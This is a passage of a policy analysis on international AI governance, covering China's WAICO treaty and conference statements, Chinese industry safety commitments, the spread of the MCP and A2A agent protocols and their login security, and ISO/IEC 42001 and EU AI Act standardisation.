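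The 2025 Action Plan has 13 points, on subjects such as open-source software, computing infrastructure, data, energy, technical standards, safety and help for developing countries. It came out three days after the Trump administration's own AI action plan, which was about winning a race. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, at Fudan University in Shanghai, reports that more than 1,500 leading figures from 73 countries and regions attended that year's conference, and that ministers from over 30 countries took part. None of those ministers had to sign the plan, and despite its title, it assigns no tasks to particular governments.

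The 2026 Chair's Statement, published in full in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), has 15 points. It covers more serious risks than the declaration China endorsed in New Delhi five months earlier. The chair wants AI to stay under human control and warns that frontier models could threaten finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. Under the eighth point, leading AI firms should be prudent in research, give their models "necessary guardrails" and deploy them safely. Under another, AI agents should have clear limits on what they may decide and leave a record of what they did.

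The chair could be this direct because no other government had to agree to the wording. For the same reason, the statement commits nobody else, and it doesn't define a guardrail or name a company. It also seems to have been written early, since the foreign ministry's copy appears to date from 17 July, the opening day, yet describes the four-day event in the past tense, as the draft of the Paris statement did.

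China's planning agency also released a collection of successful uses of AI from more than 20 countries at the conference, and an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security. The collection resembles the case studies that India published for its summit.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the 2025 conference, and President Xi Jinping promoted it that autumn at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. For a year no country publicly announced that it would join (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Then 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before the conference opened. Eight more signed over two days at the end of the month, according to the Fudan centre's *Assistant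 Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

The organisation has a treaty, founding members and a chosen headquarters city, but it was not yet operating in November. The treaty takes effect after three countries ratify it, and China became the first when its legislature approved it in early November. At a press conference on 9 November, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said there were 38 founding members and spoke of pressing on with preparations (曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua). Two more ratifications were still needed at that point.

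SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists WAICO's first 37 members. SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy from inside China, counts 16 members in Asia, including Russia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). The larger members include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Vietnam. No G7 or EU country is on the list, and neither is India. Of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, only Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya are members.

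SESEC quotes a Chinese estimate that WAICO's members have nearly half of the world's territory and population. Their share of the population is closer to about 40%, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of that. Their share of AI development is smaller still. Tanner and colleagues cite a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. These two countries matter most for frontier AI, and the United States shows no sign of joining WAICO.

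Joining WAICO does not mean siding with China on everything. Kazakhstan, a founding member, also joined Pax Silica, the American-led alliance on chips and minerals, in June 2026. South Africa, which did not sign the New Delhi declaration, was among the first to sign in Shanghai.

#### What the treaty provides

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the agreement article by article. The agreement limits WAICO to civilian uses of AI. The organisation is to match supply and demand among its members, build their skills, align their AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, support open-source work and cooperate with the UN. Its two organs are a Council of the members, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out.

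Of WAICO's functions, matching countries with suppliers is the one that resembles a trade fair. Suppose Zambia's agriculture ministry wants software that identifies crop diseases from photographs. WAICO could introduce the ministry to a Chinese supplier, train its staff and help it write the technical specification. If the specification follows Chinese standards, the next supplier will have to meet them too. This would happen without anyone signing a declaration about standards, and Zambia might be satisfied, since it would have working software that it could not have built alone.

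WAICO's members pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, which sorts countries into classes. The organisation may also accept funds from corporations and individuals and earn revenue from joint projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which may not distort the organisation's purposes. These rules are looser than Switzerland's for the Geneva summit, where sponsors will have no influence over the agenda.

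The Council decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of all members. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and 18 of them could carry a decision. Magliveras worries that just after the treaty takes effect there might be only three members, so two could hold a valid meeting. He says one vote would then be enough, but two-thirds of two is more than one, so both would have to agree. He is still right that an organisation with so few active members would be little more than a bilateral arrangement.

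The treaty is nonetheless more than any summit has produced. Governments that ratify it accept legal duties, above all to pay their contributions, and must give at least a year's notice before leaving. These duties concern the running of an organisation, and nothing in Magliveras's account obliges a member to test a model, publish a safety framework or stop anything. The Council could adopt rules later, and Magliveras thinks that binding ones would carry weight at the UN, where he sees little prospect of a treaty on AI. This seems optimistic, because the body works by consensus among 38 governments and its first stated priority is building members' capacity.

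Many other governments share that priority. Before the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, it received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. So China is offering many governments what they asked for, which the safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul largely did not.

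### The promises of Chinese AI companies

Three Chinese companies signed at Seoul but did not publish the frameworks they had promised. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a domestic text, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed industry body. Signatories updated these commitments at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, in a session convened by the China AI Safety and Development Association, and five new companies joined.

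*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* quotes the main pledges. Signatories promise to assess the safety of models before making them public and to keep testing them afterwards, including with red-teaming and "alignment checks", which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intended. They also promise to set up ways to manage security flaws and fix them promptly. The 2025 update adds a promise to assess the misuse of AI "in frontier fields" more thoroughly.

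Much of this resembles the Seoul commitments, which also require risk assessment before release and cover a model's whole life. But unlike the Seoul text, the Chinese pledges quoted in the paper contain no thresholds and no promise to stop if an assessment goes badly, only "timely measures for remediation". They also set no deadline for publishing.

The central pledge was also easy to make, because Chinese law already required much of it. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The assessment mainly checks whether a model's content upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and respects individual rights. A national standard from April 2025 lists 31 kinds of risk, mostly in the same areas. A company that had passed could reasonably say it had kept its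 promise to assess models before release, even if it knew nothing about whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. The commitments that went beyond the law were red-teaming, alignment checks and the 2025 clause on frontier misuse.

There is very little public evidence of compliance. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability, but it did not publish the results. SemiAnalysis's count of Chinese models suggests that not publishing results is normal. In November 2025 a government-affiliated institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, reported on 15 code-writing models from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series, and judged two to be high-risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code. The report shows that outsiders in China can check signatories' models, but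 it does not show whether the companies had done their own tests.

The rating is "impossible to tell". Z.ai, which signed both the Seoul and the Chinese commitments, shows why their wording matters. Anyone can see that it broke its Seoul promise, because it has published no framework. But outsiders cannot tell whether it has kept the Chinese commitments, since a company can test its models thoroughly and keep the results to itself. Breaking the Chinese pledge would probably have no direct consequences for a company, though a regulator could refuse to register a model it found to be badly tested, a power that AISI does not have.

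### A framework with yellow and red lines

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, released a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for developers to adopt. Of the Chinese texts, it comes closest to what the Seoul signatories promised.

The framework has two kinds of limit. A yellow line is an early warning, and developers whose models approach one should add protections and oversee the work more closely before continuing. A red line marks unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead to restrictions on development or release. One red line for biology is making it easier to obtain and spread harmful agents. The framework prescribes tests such as WMDP-Bio, which measures knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and LAB-Bench, which measures practical research skills in biology. Developers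 should estimate a model's abilities before training it, test it before release and continue monitoring it afterwards.

The laboratory also applied the scheme in a technical report that month, which found that none of the recent models tested had crossed a red line. It could not rule out that most had passed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks, and it placed most in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. Those models are now far out of date, but the Seoul text was meant to encourage laboratories to publish results against stated limits in this way.

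Chinese companies had not followed with frameworks of their own by June 2026. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* proposes that regulators require them. The paper argues that thresholds and tests would fit prevention and monitoring, the first two phases of the emergency system China already uses for earthquakes and epidemics. That is a sensible route, since Chinese developers respond much more reliably to their regulators than to model documents.

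### Commercial audience or state policy?

Supporters of the Shanghai conference think it is useful because it brings companies and officials together. Liu Yuanchun, president of Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, praised the 2026 edition for discussing technology, supply chains and governance together (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026)). Shanghai has buyers, governments and people asking for safety pledges, whereas CES has nobody asking for pledges and Bletchley had few customers. A minister visiting Shanghai may both vote in WAICO and buy products shown in the exhibition hall.

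Critics can answer that the texts come from one government. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business news service, saw WAICO's launch as a sign of Beijing's ambition to lead on AI standards and infrastructure. Magliveras calls the organisation a project that China devised and has so far carried out alone. Even *China's WAICO proposal and the reordering of global AI governance* (Xu, 2025), a commentary on the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, called the proposal "a geopolitical signal". *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for a different Chinese conference, lists the 2025 Action Plan among countries' national policies, beside guidance from Singapore and the United States. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres praised WAICO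 as a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi had proposed in 2023, which also traces the organisation to Chinese policy.

The second reading fits the declarations better. No other government signed the 2024 and 2025 declarations, and the eighth point of the 2026 statement had no visible effect on the exhibitors. The city's summary of the 2026 results lists investments, purchases and a treaty, but no safety promises from companies. Companies have made only one set of promises at the conference, in 2025, and it updated a text they had already signed elsewhere.

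A text can still matter when it is state policy. A Chinese company that reads that AI must remain under human control knows that the same government writes its licensing rules. Two months after the 2025 conference, China updated its non-binding AI safety framework and added preventing loss of control as a principle. The conference probably helps predict what Chinese regulators will ask for more than it influences them.

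The commercial reading is more plausible for technical standards, where WAICO could matter a lot. The chair's 2026 statement supports mutual recognition of standards between countries, which would lower costs for exporters, and China has by far the most AI products to export among the members. SESEC leaves open whether the organisation will lead to real pluralism or to the de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards. The answer will appear in purchasing documents sooner than in declarations. If ministries in Ethiopia or Indonesia start writing Chinese test requirements into their contracts, suppliers from other countries will have to meet them too.

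## Connection rules for AI agents: standards spread at vendor conferences

WAICO may in time spread Chinese technical standards through government contracts. American companies have already spread two technical rules for AI agents without a treaty or a ministry's help. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by using other software, for example to search a company's files or book a meeting. The agent and the software need a protocol, an agreed way to exchange messages. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects models to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other. Both began outside standards bodies, and companies adopted them without signing a pledge.

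### What the protocols do

Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* described the problem that developers had to write a new connector for every data source. If ten AI applications each need to reach 50 services, such as calendars and databases, developers may have to write 500 connectors. With a common protocol, each application and each service implements it once, for a total of 60 implementations.

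Zhou, Zhang and colleagues describe three roles in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026). The host is the application a person uses, such as a chatbot. The client is a component inside the host that handles the connections. The server is a program that offers tools or data, and it may run on the user's computer or on the internet.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find her notes on otters, which she keeps with an online service. Under the current version of MCP, which the project published in July 2026, the request goes like this:

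1. The client asks the service's server for a list of its tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, its purpose and the information it needs.
2. The host gives the model the user's question together with the list.
3. The model picks the tool called "search" and supplies the term "otters". It can't run the search itself, so it only writes out the request.
4. The client sends the request over the web. Labels on the outside give the protocol version, the kind of request and the tool's name, so security software can allow or block it without reading the contents.
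5. The server checks whether this user may run the search, if its owner has set up such a check, and then runs it.
6. The server returns the notes, and the model uses them to write its answer.

A tool sometimes needs more input, such as confirmation before it deletes data. The server then replies with a request for that input, and the client gets the user's answer and resends the original request with the answer attached.

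Earlier versions began with a handshake, in which client and server opened a session. A service running on many machines then had to route later requests to a machine with a record of that session. The July version removed the handshake, so any machine can answer any request. That suits companies with heavy traffic, but software that supports only the new version can't communicate with software that supports only the old one.

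A2A covers work that one agent hands to another. *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manager who wants to hire a software engineer. The manager's agent reads other agents' "agent cards", which list what each can do, and asks a suitable one to find candidates. That agent works out how to do the task, which may take days, and reports its progress until it has a result. An MCP tool, by contrast, usually performs a single defined operation.

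### How rivals came to adopt them

| Date | Step | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2024 | Anthropic releases MCP | Company website |
| 26 March 2025 | OpenAI adopts MCP | Online announcement |
| 9 April 2025 | Google launches A2A with more than 50 partners | Google Cloud Next, Las Vegas |
| 19 May 2025 | Microsoft announces MCP support across its products | Microsoft Build |
| 20 May 2025 | Google announces MCP support in its Gemini developer tools | Google I/O |
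| 23 June 2025 | Google hands A2A to the Linux Foundation | Open Source Summit, Denver |
| 9 December 2025 | Anthropic gives MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation | Online announcement |
| 17 August 2026 | A2A moves to the same foundation | Online announcement |

Half of these steps took place at conferences, but the most surprising one, OpenAI's adoption of Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), did not. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025) reported that Sam Altman had announced the move, and noted that Anthropic was OpenAI's best-funded start-up rival. OpenAI told developers that it was also working on support in its API and ChatGPT's desktop application, in a message that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. By December, the project's official blog (Model Context Protocol, 2025) listed ChatGPT among the platforms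 with full support, so OpenAI appears to have done what it said.

At its Build conference in May, Microsoft (2025) announced MCP support in GitHub, Copilot Studio, Windows 11 and other products, and joined MCP's steering committee. The next day, at Google I/O, *Building with AI* (Velloso, 2025) announced MCP support for Gemini's API. Developers now had good reason to expect that one MCP server would work with products from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

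A company that runs a developer conference also owns the platform its audience builds on. Microsoft could build MCP into Windows, whereas the organiser of CES can't change what exhibitors sell. But the conferences probably sped up adoption more than they caused it. OpenAI had adopted MCP two months earlier, and Google described A2A as a complement to MCP when it launched A2A in April.

Google also promised at that launch that a production-ready version of A2A would follow later in 2025. The first stable specification came out in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), so Google missed its deadline. The delay did no obvious harm, since the number of supporting organisations roughly tripled in the first year, to more than 150.

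Anthropic and Google then gave up ownership of their protocols. A company that builds on a rival's protocol risks that the rival will change it to suit its own products, and a non-profit owner reduces that risk. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, started with MCP, Block's goose and OpenAI's AGENTS.md (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that the foundation had grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250 in eight months. But OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all adopted MCP while Anthropic still controlled it, so neutral ownership can't have been a precondition for adoption. It may matter more for keeping rivals involved. Amazon's cloud division, for instance, contributed the MCP extension for long-running tasks.

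The protocols now have their own conferences. The New York meeting on MCP in April 2026 drew 1,200 people, twice as many as the previous one, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Is Now Enterprise Infrastructure* (2026). The year's programme also included events in Seoul, Shanghai, Tokyo, Toronto and Nairobi (Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Announces Global 2026 Events Program*). Changes to MCP go through numbered written proposals, so it is unclear what part these meetings play in the drafting.

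### How much use they get

In July, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported that developers download MCP's official software kits close to half a billion times a month, up from 97 million in December 2025. On the same day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the figure more cautiously at over 400 million, and added that Claude's directory listed more than 950 servers. The official public registry held 49,562 records in October. The project has 17,327 contributors from 3,688 organisations, according to the foundation's *Model Context Protocol* project page.

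These numbers overstate use. An automated system that rebuilds a program every night may download the kit each time, and anyone can register a server and forget about it. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) examined 8,401 projects and classed more than half as low-value or abandoned. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, has better evidence of real use. Its director of AI strategy reported in July 2026 that agents made nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service each month.

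A2A has no comparable download count, and an organisation that supports a protocol may not use it, but A2A does have some large users. Huawei has made it the standard link between Celia, the assistant built into its phones, and the agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is connecting to phone assistants in the same way, so that a user can start a call or send a message by asking the assistant. Huawei adopted a protocol that Google wrote, without the need for diplomacy, even though US export controls have cut it off from much American technology.

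### Why companies comply without a pledge

If a firm sells an AI assistant that doesn't support MCP, its customers can't use the thousands of existing MCP servers, so the firm must write its own connectors or persuade each service to write one. Customers soon notice when a competitor's product has connections that theirs lacks. A calendar company has a similar problem, because without an MCP server its customers' assistants may not be able to reach their calendars. Each new adopter makes staying out a greater disadvantage, which economists call a network effect.

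A pledge to follow a connection protocol would add little, because a developer who leaves out part of the protocol finds out when the connection fails. By contrast, companies that signed the Seoul commitments but published no safety framework kept selling their models, and most customers could not have told the difference. The need to connect also puts pressure on rivals. IBM merged its own Agent Communication Protocol into A2A in August 2025, within five months of A2A's launch.

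However, network effects enforce only the rules a connection needs to work, and the July 2026 revision of MCP is a good test of this. In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 servers at random from the official registry. On 24 October and again on 24 November, they contacted each server once in the new form and once in the old. Among servers whose accepted versions they could identify, 80% accepted only the old form in October and 73% in November. Because many servers share an operator, they estimate a range of 59% to 82% for November.

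Of the 422 old-version servers that could be classified both times, 27 had added support for the new version a month later, 16 of them on a single domain. None had dropped the old version. More than half of the sampled entries were added to the registry after the new version came out, so forgotten software can't fully explain the slow uptake. The figures may somewhat understate the change, because some servers required a login before answering new-version requests.

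These server owners broke no rules. The project has set no date for retiring the older versions, and it promises at least twelve months' notice before it removes a feature. As long as most clients can fall back on the handshake, a server loses few connections by waiting. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that clients keep the fallback. This is sensible advice, but it also removes server owners' main reason to update. The big vendors announced support for the new version the day it came out, so the endorsements on the project's blog are a poor guide to what the typical server does.

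### Logins came later

Security shows the same limit more seriously, because a server that lets everyone in still connects perfectly well. MCP's rules on who may use a server arrived in stages, which Zhou and colleagues trace up to November 2025:

| Version | What it added on authorisation |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No compulsory check for servers on the internet |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 as the framework for logins over the web |
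| June 2025 | A way for clients to find the right login service; checks that a token was issued for the server receiving it |
| November 2025 | A preferred new way for applications to identify themselves |
| July 2026 | Further checks on login services; the older method of automatic registration marked for removal |

OAuth is the system behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". It lets a person give an application limited access to an account without handing over the password. The application receives a token, a kind of temporary pass, which the service checks at each request.

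The first rules were therefore only four months late. Anthropic had an excuse, since MCP began mainly as a way to connect programs on a person's own computer, where outsiders can't normally reach the server. But its launch announcement already said that tools for remote servers were coming soon, so the need for logins was foreseeable. The version that introduced OAuth is dated 26 March 2025, the day OpenAI announced its support, and adoption then moved much faster than security practice. On the day it endorsed MCP at Build, Microsoft also warned, in *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025), that MCP's authentication standards were "new and inconsistently adopted" and that OAuth was optional. The March version apparently described how to build a web login but didn't require every server to have one.

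Zhou and colleagues used search engines that index devices on the internet to find 28,715 possible MCP servers, and confirmed that 7,973 were live. Of these, 40.55% had no authentication, 30.45% used OAuth, and 29% relied on a fixed key or token. Most of the unprotected servers they looked at were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them, but one, a company's internal customer system, exposed more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses to anyone who queried it.

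The researchers then tested 119 of the servers that did use OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Many of the flaws could lead to leaked data or a stolen account. These 119 are not typical of all OAuth servers, because the researchers could test only those that let a new application register itself automatically. They also had to leave out 316 servers behind strict company access controls, which were probably safer. The result is still bad, because the operators of the 119 had tried to follow the recommended method. Automatic registration was the most common source of flaws, and it still works even though the July revision marked it for removal.

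A smaller survey suggests that hosting platforms' settings get logins adopted. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) sampled 179 servers from two public registries. Among those on commercial hosting platforms, 94.6% enforced OAuth before a request reached the server. One company, Cloudflare, hosted 85.5% of the reachable servers. Probably few of the developers had studied the authorisation rules, and the host's settings enforced logins for them. By contrast, in the random sample of 1,000 by Wang and colleagues, only 29% of servers turned away a caller without credentials in October, although others may ask for a login only when someone tries to run a tool.

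The owner of a platform can also refuse to list an unsafe server. Microsoft said at Build that the Windows 11 registry would accept a server only if its developer signed the code, declared the privileges the server needs and submitted it to security tests. The server also could not change its tools' definitions while running. Microsoft warned that these requirements might change. Such requirements are stronger than most summit pledges, because a developer who ignores them cannot reach Windows users through the registry. But the platform owner writes them, and can relax them if they keep too many developers away.

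### Official work on agent standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 (Werner, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Promote Secure, Interoperable Autonomous Systems*). The American counterpart of AISI, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is in charge of it. By the time of the announcement, MCP was almost 15 months old, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had all endorsed it roughly nine or more months earlier.

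NIST leaves the lead to industry. Under the first pillar of its *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, "Facilitating Industry-led Standards", it hosts technical meetings and looks for gaps in existing work. This is reasonable for connection rules, which companies have a strong incentive to get right. MCP reached its fifth version in 20 months, less time than a formal committee often needs for its first. The case for following industry is weaker on security, because the market has pushed companies much less there. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* includes agents' security among NIST's aims, so the gap analyses could be useful if government buyers then refuse products that fall short.

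Formal standards did come first in one area, authorisation. OAuth comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open body whose participants write many of the internet's technical standards. Two of the documents that MCP's March 2025 version drew on date from 2015. The engineers who added logins to MCP could adapt rules that a committee had already debated for years. Without that work, MCP's first authorisation rules would probably have come much later than four months after its launch.

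Companies still write the first drafts of these standards. Anthropic has since opened a research preview of a Model Hardware Standard, a specification for agents that operate physical devices, to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers. A missing login on a notes service exposes somebody's notes, but on a laboratory robot it could injure someone, so this standard needs authorisation rules in its first version.

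## ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standards for the AI Act

Companies follow the connection rules for AI agents because software that ignores them fails to connect. Most formal AI standards cover how an organisation manages its systems, so a company can ignore them and its software will still work. It feels pressure to comply only if a customer, auditor or regulator asks. That pressure comes from customers and auditors for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, and from the law for the European standards that CEN and CENELEC are writing for the EU's AI Act.

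### From proposal to published standard

ISO and IEC write AI standards in a joint committee known as SC 42. By July 2026 it had published 44 and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards office. A text normally goes through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national member suggests a subject and an outline | Two-thirds of the committee members voting agree, and at least five offer experts |
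| Working draft | A small group of experts writes the text | Agreement in the group |
| Committee draft | National members send in comments | Broad agreement on a revised text |
| Enquiry draft | All ISO and IEC members can comment and vote for 12 weeks | Two-thirds of committee members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Final draft | Members vote yes or no for eight weeks | The same majorities |
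| Publication | ISO and IEC sell the standard | Members review it at least every five years |

Suppose 30 committee members vote on an enquiry draft, 22 for and 8 against. Support is 73%, above the required two-thirds, but the draft fails because 27% of the votes are against it, more than the one-quarter allowed. Eight countries can therefore block a text that most members want, which gives working groups good reason to soften a disputed clause long before the vote.

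CEN and CENELEC follow a similar path, with a public enquiry, a formal vote of their national members and then ratification. Anyone in a member country can comment during the enquiry without joining a standards body, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains. (ETUC is the European Trade Union Confederation.)

Taking part in the drafting is harder. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, explains that a company pays a membership fee to its national standards body and can then ask to join the national delegation. A company with offices in several countries can join the national body in each of them. Experts usually cover their own travel and hotels, and their employers pay their wages. These costs are a much greater burden for a charity than for a software multinational. One non-profit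 expert told the group that it took nine months just to get access to the documents.

The EU partly funds four organisations that represent consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses. Their grants total about €4.2 million a year and cover standards on every subject, not only AI. The organisations can speak in the committees but cannot vote.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its AI work, whatever the AI does. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, a company must assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge. Senior managers must also approve an AI policy, and the company must consider how its systems could affect people outside it.

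An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls, which are specific measures on subjects such as data, testing, suppliers and what users need to know. A company writes a Statement of Applicability, recording which controls it uses and why it has left out the others. A firm that only buys AI tools can reasonably leave out some of the controls on building them.

A company that wants a certificate pays a private certification body to audit it, since ISO doesn't inspect companies or issue certificates itself. The auditors first read the company's documents, then check on site or remotely whether staff follow them. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year. National accreditation bodies check the certification bodies. Since 2025, another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set out what auditors of AI management systems need to know and do.

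Accreditation spread slowly. The British Standards Institution (BSI) announced that it was the first certification body with both British and Dutch accreditation for the AI standard. It added American accreditation in March (BSI, 2026), a few weeks after its competitor DQS (DQS, 2026). Lagonsin (2026), in *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation*, reported that only four bodies had accreditation from Australia and New Zealand by September. Unaccredited bodies can sell certificates too, so a buyer needs to check whether a supplier's certificate came from an accredited one.

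The certification system has built-in conflicts of interest. The audited company chooses and pays its auditor, who wants to be hired again. BSI is also Britain's national standards body, so it helps write standards and then sells audits against them. Accreditation exists partly to limit these conflicts, and it has worked fairly well for older standards on quality and information security.

### Who holds a certificate

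Amazon's cloud division announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024, and Anthropic announced one in January 2025. Google and Microsoft hold certificates for some of their AI services. Much smaller firms do too. Genesys' *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* advertises the software company's certification, and BSI's *Accelleo becomes one of first in its field to achieve AI certification* (2026) reports the certification of a British AI company that works for the defence sector.

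There seems to be no reliable public total of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. ISO surveys valid certificates for its management standards each year, but the AI standard isn't among the 16 in GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025). The survey counted about 1.47 million certificates for ISO 9001, on quality management, and 96,709 for the two-decade-old ISO/IEC 27001, on information security. The AI total must be far smaller, since BSI could still call Accelleo one of the first in its field to be certified in May 2026.

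A certificate also covers only what its scope statement describes. The Danish software company Auditdata (2026) has published one that covers the use of AI to support software development, in consulting and in internal processes. The certification body made its decision a week after the auditors' site visit on 2 April, and the next check is due within a year. The certificate does not guarantee that a particular product is safe, and its text states that it "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services".

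### One control, from wording to evidence

One of the 38 controls requires an organisation to decide how it will verify and validate an AI system and what counts as passing, and to document both.

Pellworth, an invented company, makes software that shortlists job applicants. In March its head of product signs a test plan for version 3. The software must shortlist at least 90% of the past applicants whom human recruiters judged suitable, and at least 85% of those in every group by sex and age. In May version 3 scores 92% overall but only 79% for women over 50. Pellworth blocks the release and finds that the software penalises career breaks. After retraining, the software scores 91% overall and 87% for women over 50, and Pellworth releases it in June.

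In September the auditor picks two of the year's six releases, including this one, and asks for the evidence:

- the test plan, with a date showing that the criteria came before the results;
- results that belong to the exact version customers received;
- the record that blocked the release in May, and the retest;
- the approval in June, from someone with the authority to give it under Pellworth's own rules.

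She also asks a tester to explain the procedure without notes. She would not accept a policy promising "rigorous testing", a sales presentation, or a test report written the week before her visit. The failed test helps Pellworth because it is good evidence that the procedure can stop a release. If the records for the other release are missing, she reports a nonconformity, and Pellworth must explain the cause and fix the problem. If no release has any records, Pellworth won't get its certificate until it solves the problem.

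Suppose Pellworth had set its pass mark at 60%. The auditor could ask how that fits with the company's own assessment of the harm to applicants, but the standard sets no minimum she could point to. A company that sets itself an easy test, justifies it on paper and passes can hold the same certificate as a company that sets a hard one.

### What the standard leaves out

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on a model's capabilities. Unlike the Seoul commitments, it has no thresholds for intolerable risk and no requirement to stop development when a model reaches one. It doesn't require outsiders to test the model, and the auditor mostly reads records and interviews staff. The company need not publish its test results or the audit report. The standard also leaves technical security to ISO/IEC 27001, as AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001* notes, so a company could meet the standard and still protect its model weights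 poorly.

In February 2026, a year after it was certified to ISO/IEC 42001, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. The standard allowed this because a certified company may change its policies as long as it follows its procedure for changing them.

This limit reflects the standard's purpose more than a fault. The standard has to suit a hospital that buys one scheduling tool as well as a company that trains frontier models, and a number that fitted one wouldn't suit the other. A capability limit written in 2023 would also have been out of date long before the five-year review. SC 42 could write a separate standard for the most capable models, but the drafts on Luxembourg's list don't suggest that one is close. Only a guidance document on risks in generative AI comes near the subject, and guidance contains no requirements for an auditor to check.

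### The Commission's order for European standards

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure. These duties are broad; for example, a provider must reduce risks to an "acceptable" level, but the Act sets no numerical threshold. The EU has regulated product safety this way since 1985, putting general requirements in the law and technical details in harmonised standards.

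In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards on ten aspects of AI, a list that The European Files sets out. The work went to their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which they had created in 2021. The European Commission described the rest of the procedure in a long reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, in February 2026:

1. JTC 21 drafts the standard, while Commission officials attend as observers without a vote.
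2. The draft goes through public enquiry and the national members' vote.
3. The Commission assesses whether the finished text really covers the legal requirements.
4. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
5. From then on, a company that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity with the parts of the law that the standard covers.

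A member state or the European Parliament can still object later, and the Commission can then withdraw the reference.

The presumption shifts the burden of argument from Pellworth, whose hiring software is high-risk, to the regulator. If Pellworth shows that it followed the standard, the regulator must find a fault in that. Without a standard to follow, Pellworth must persuade the regulator that its own method satisfies the Act. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own compliance without an outside auditor, so the wording of the standards matters even more.

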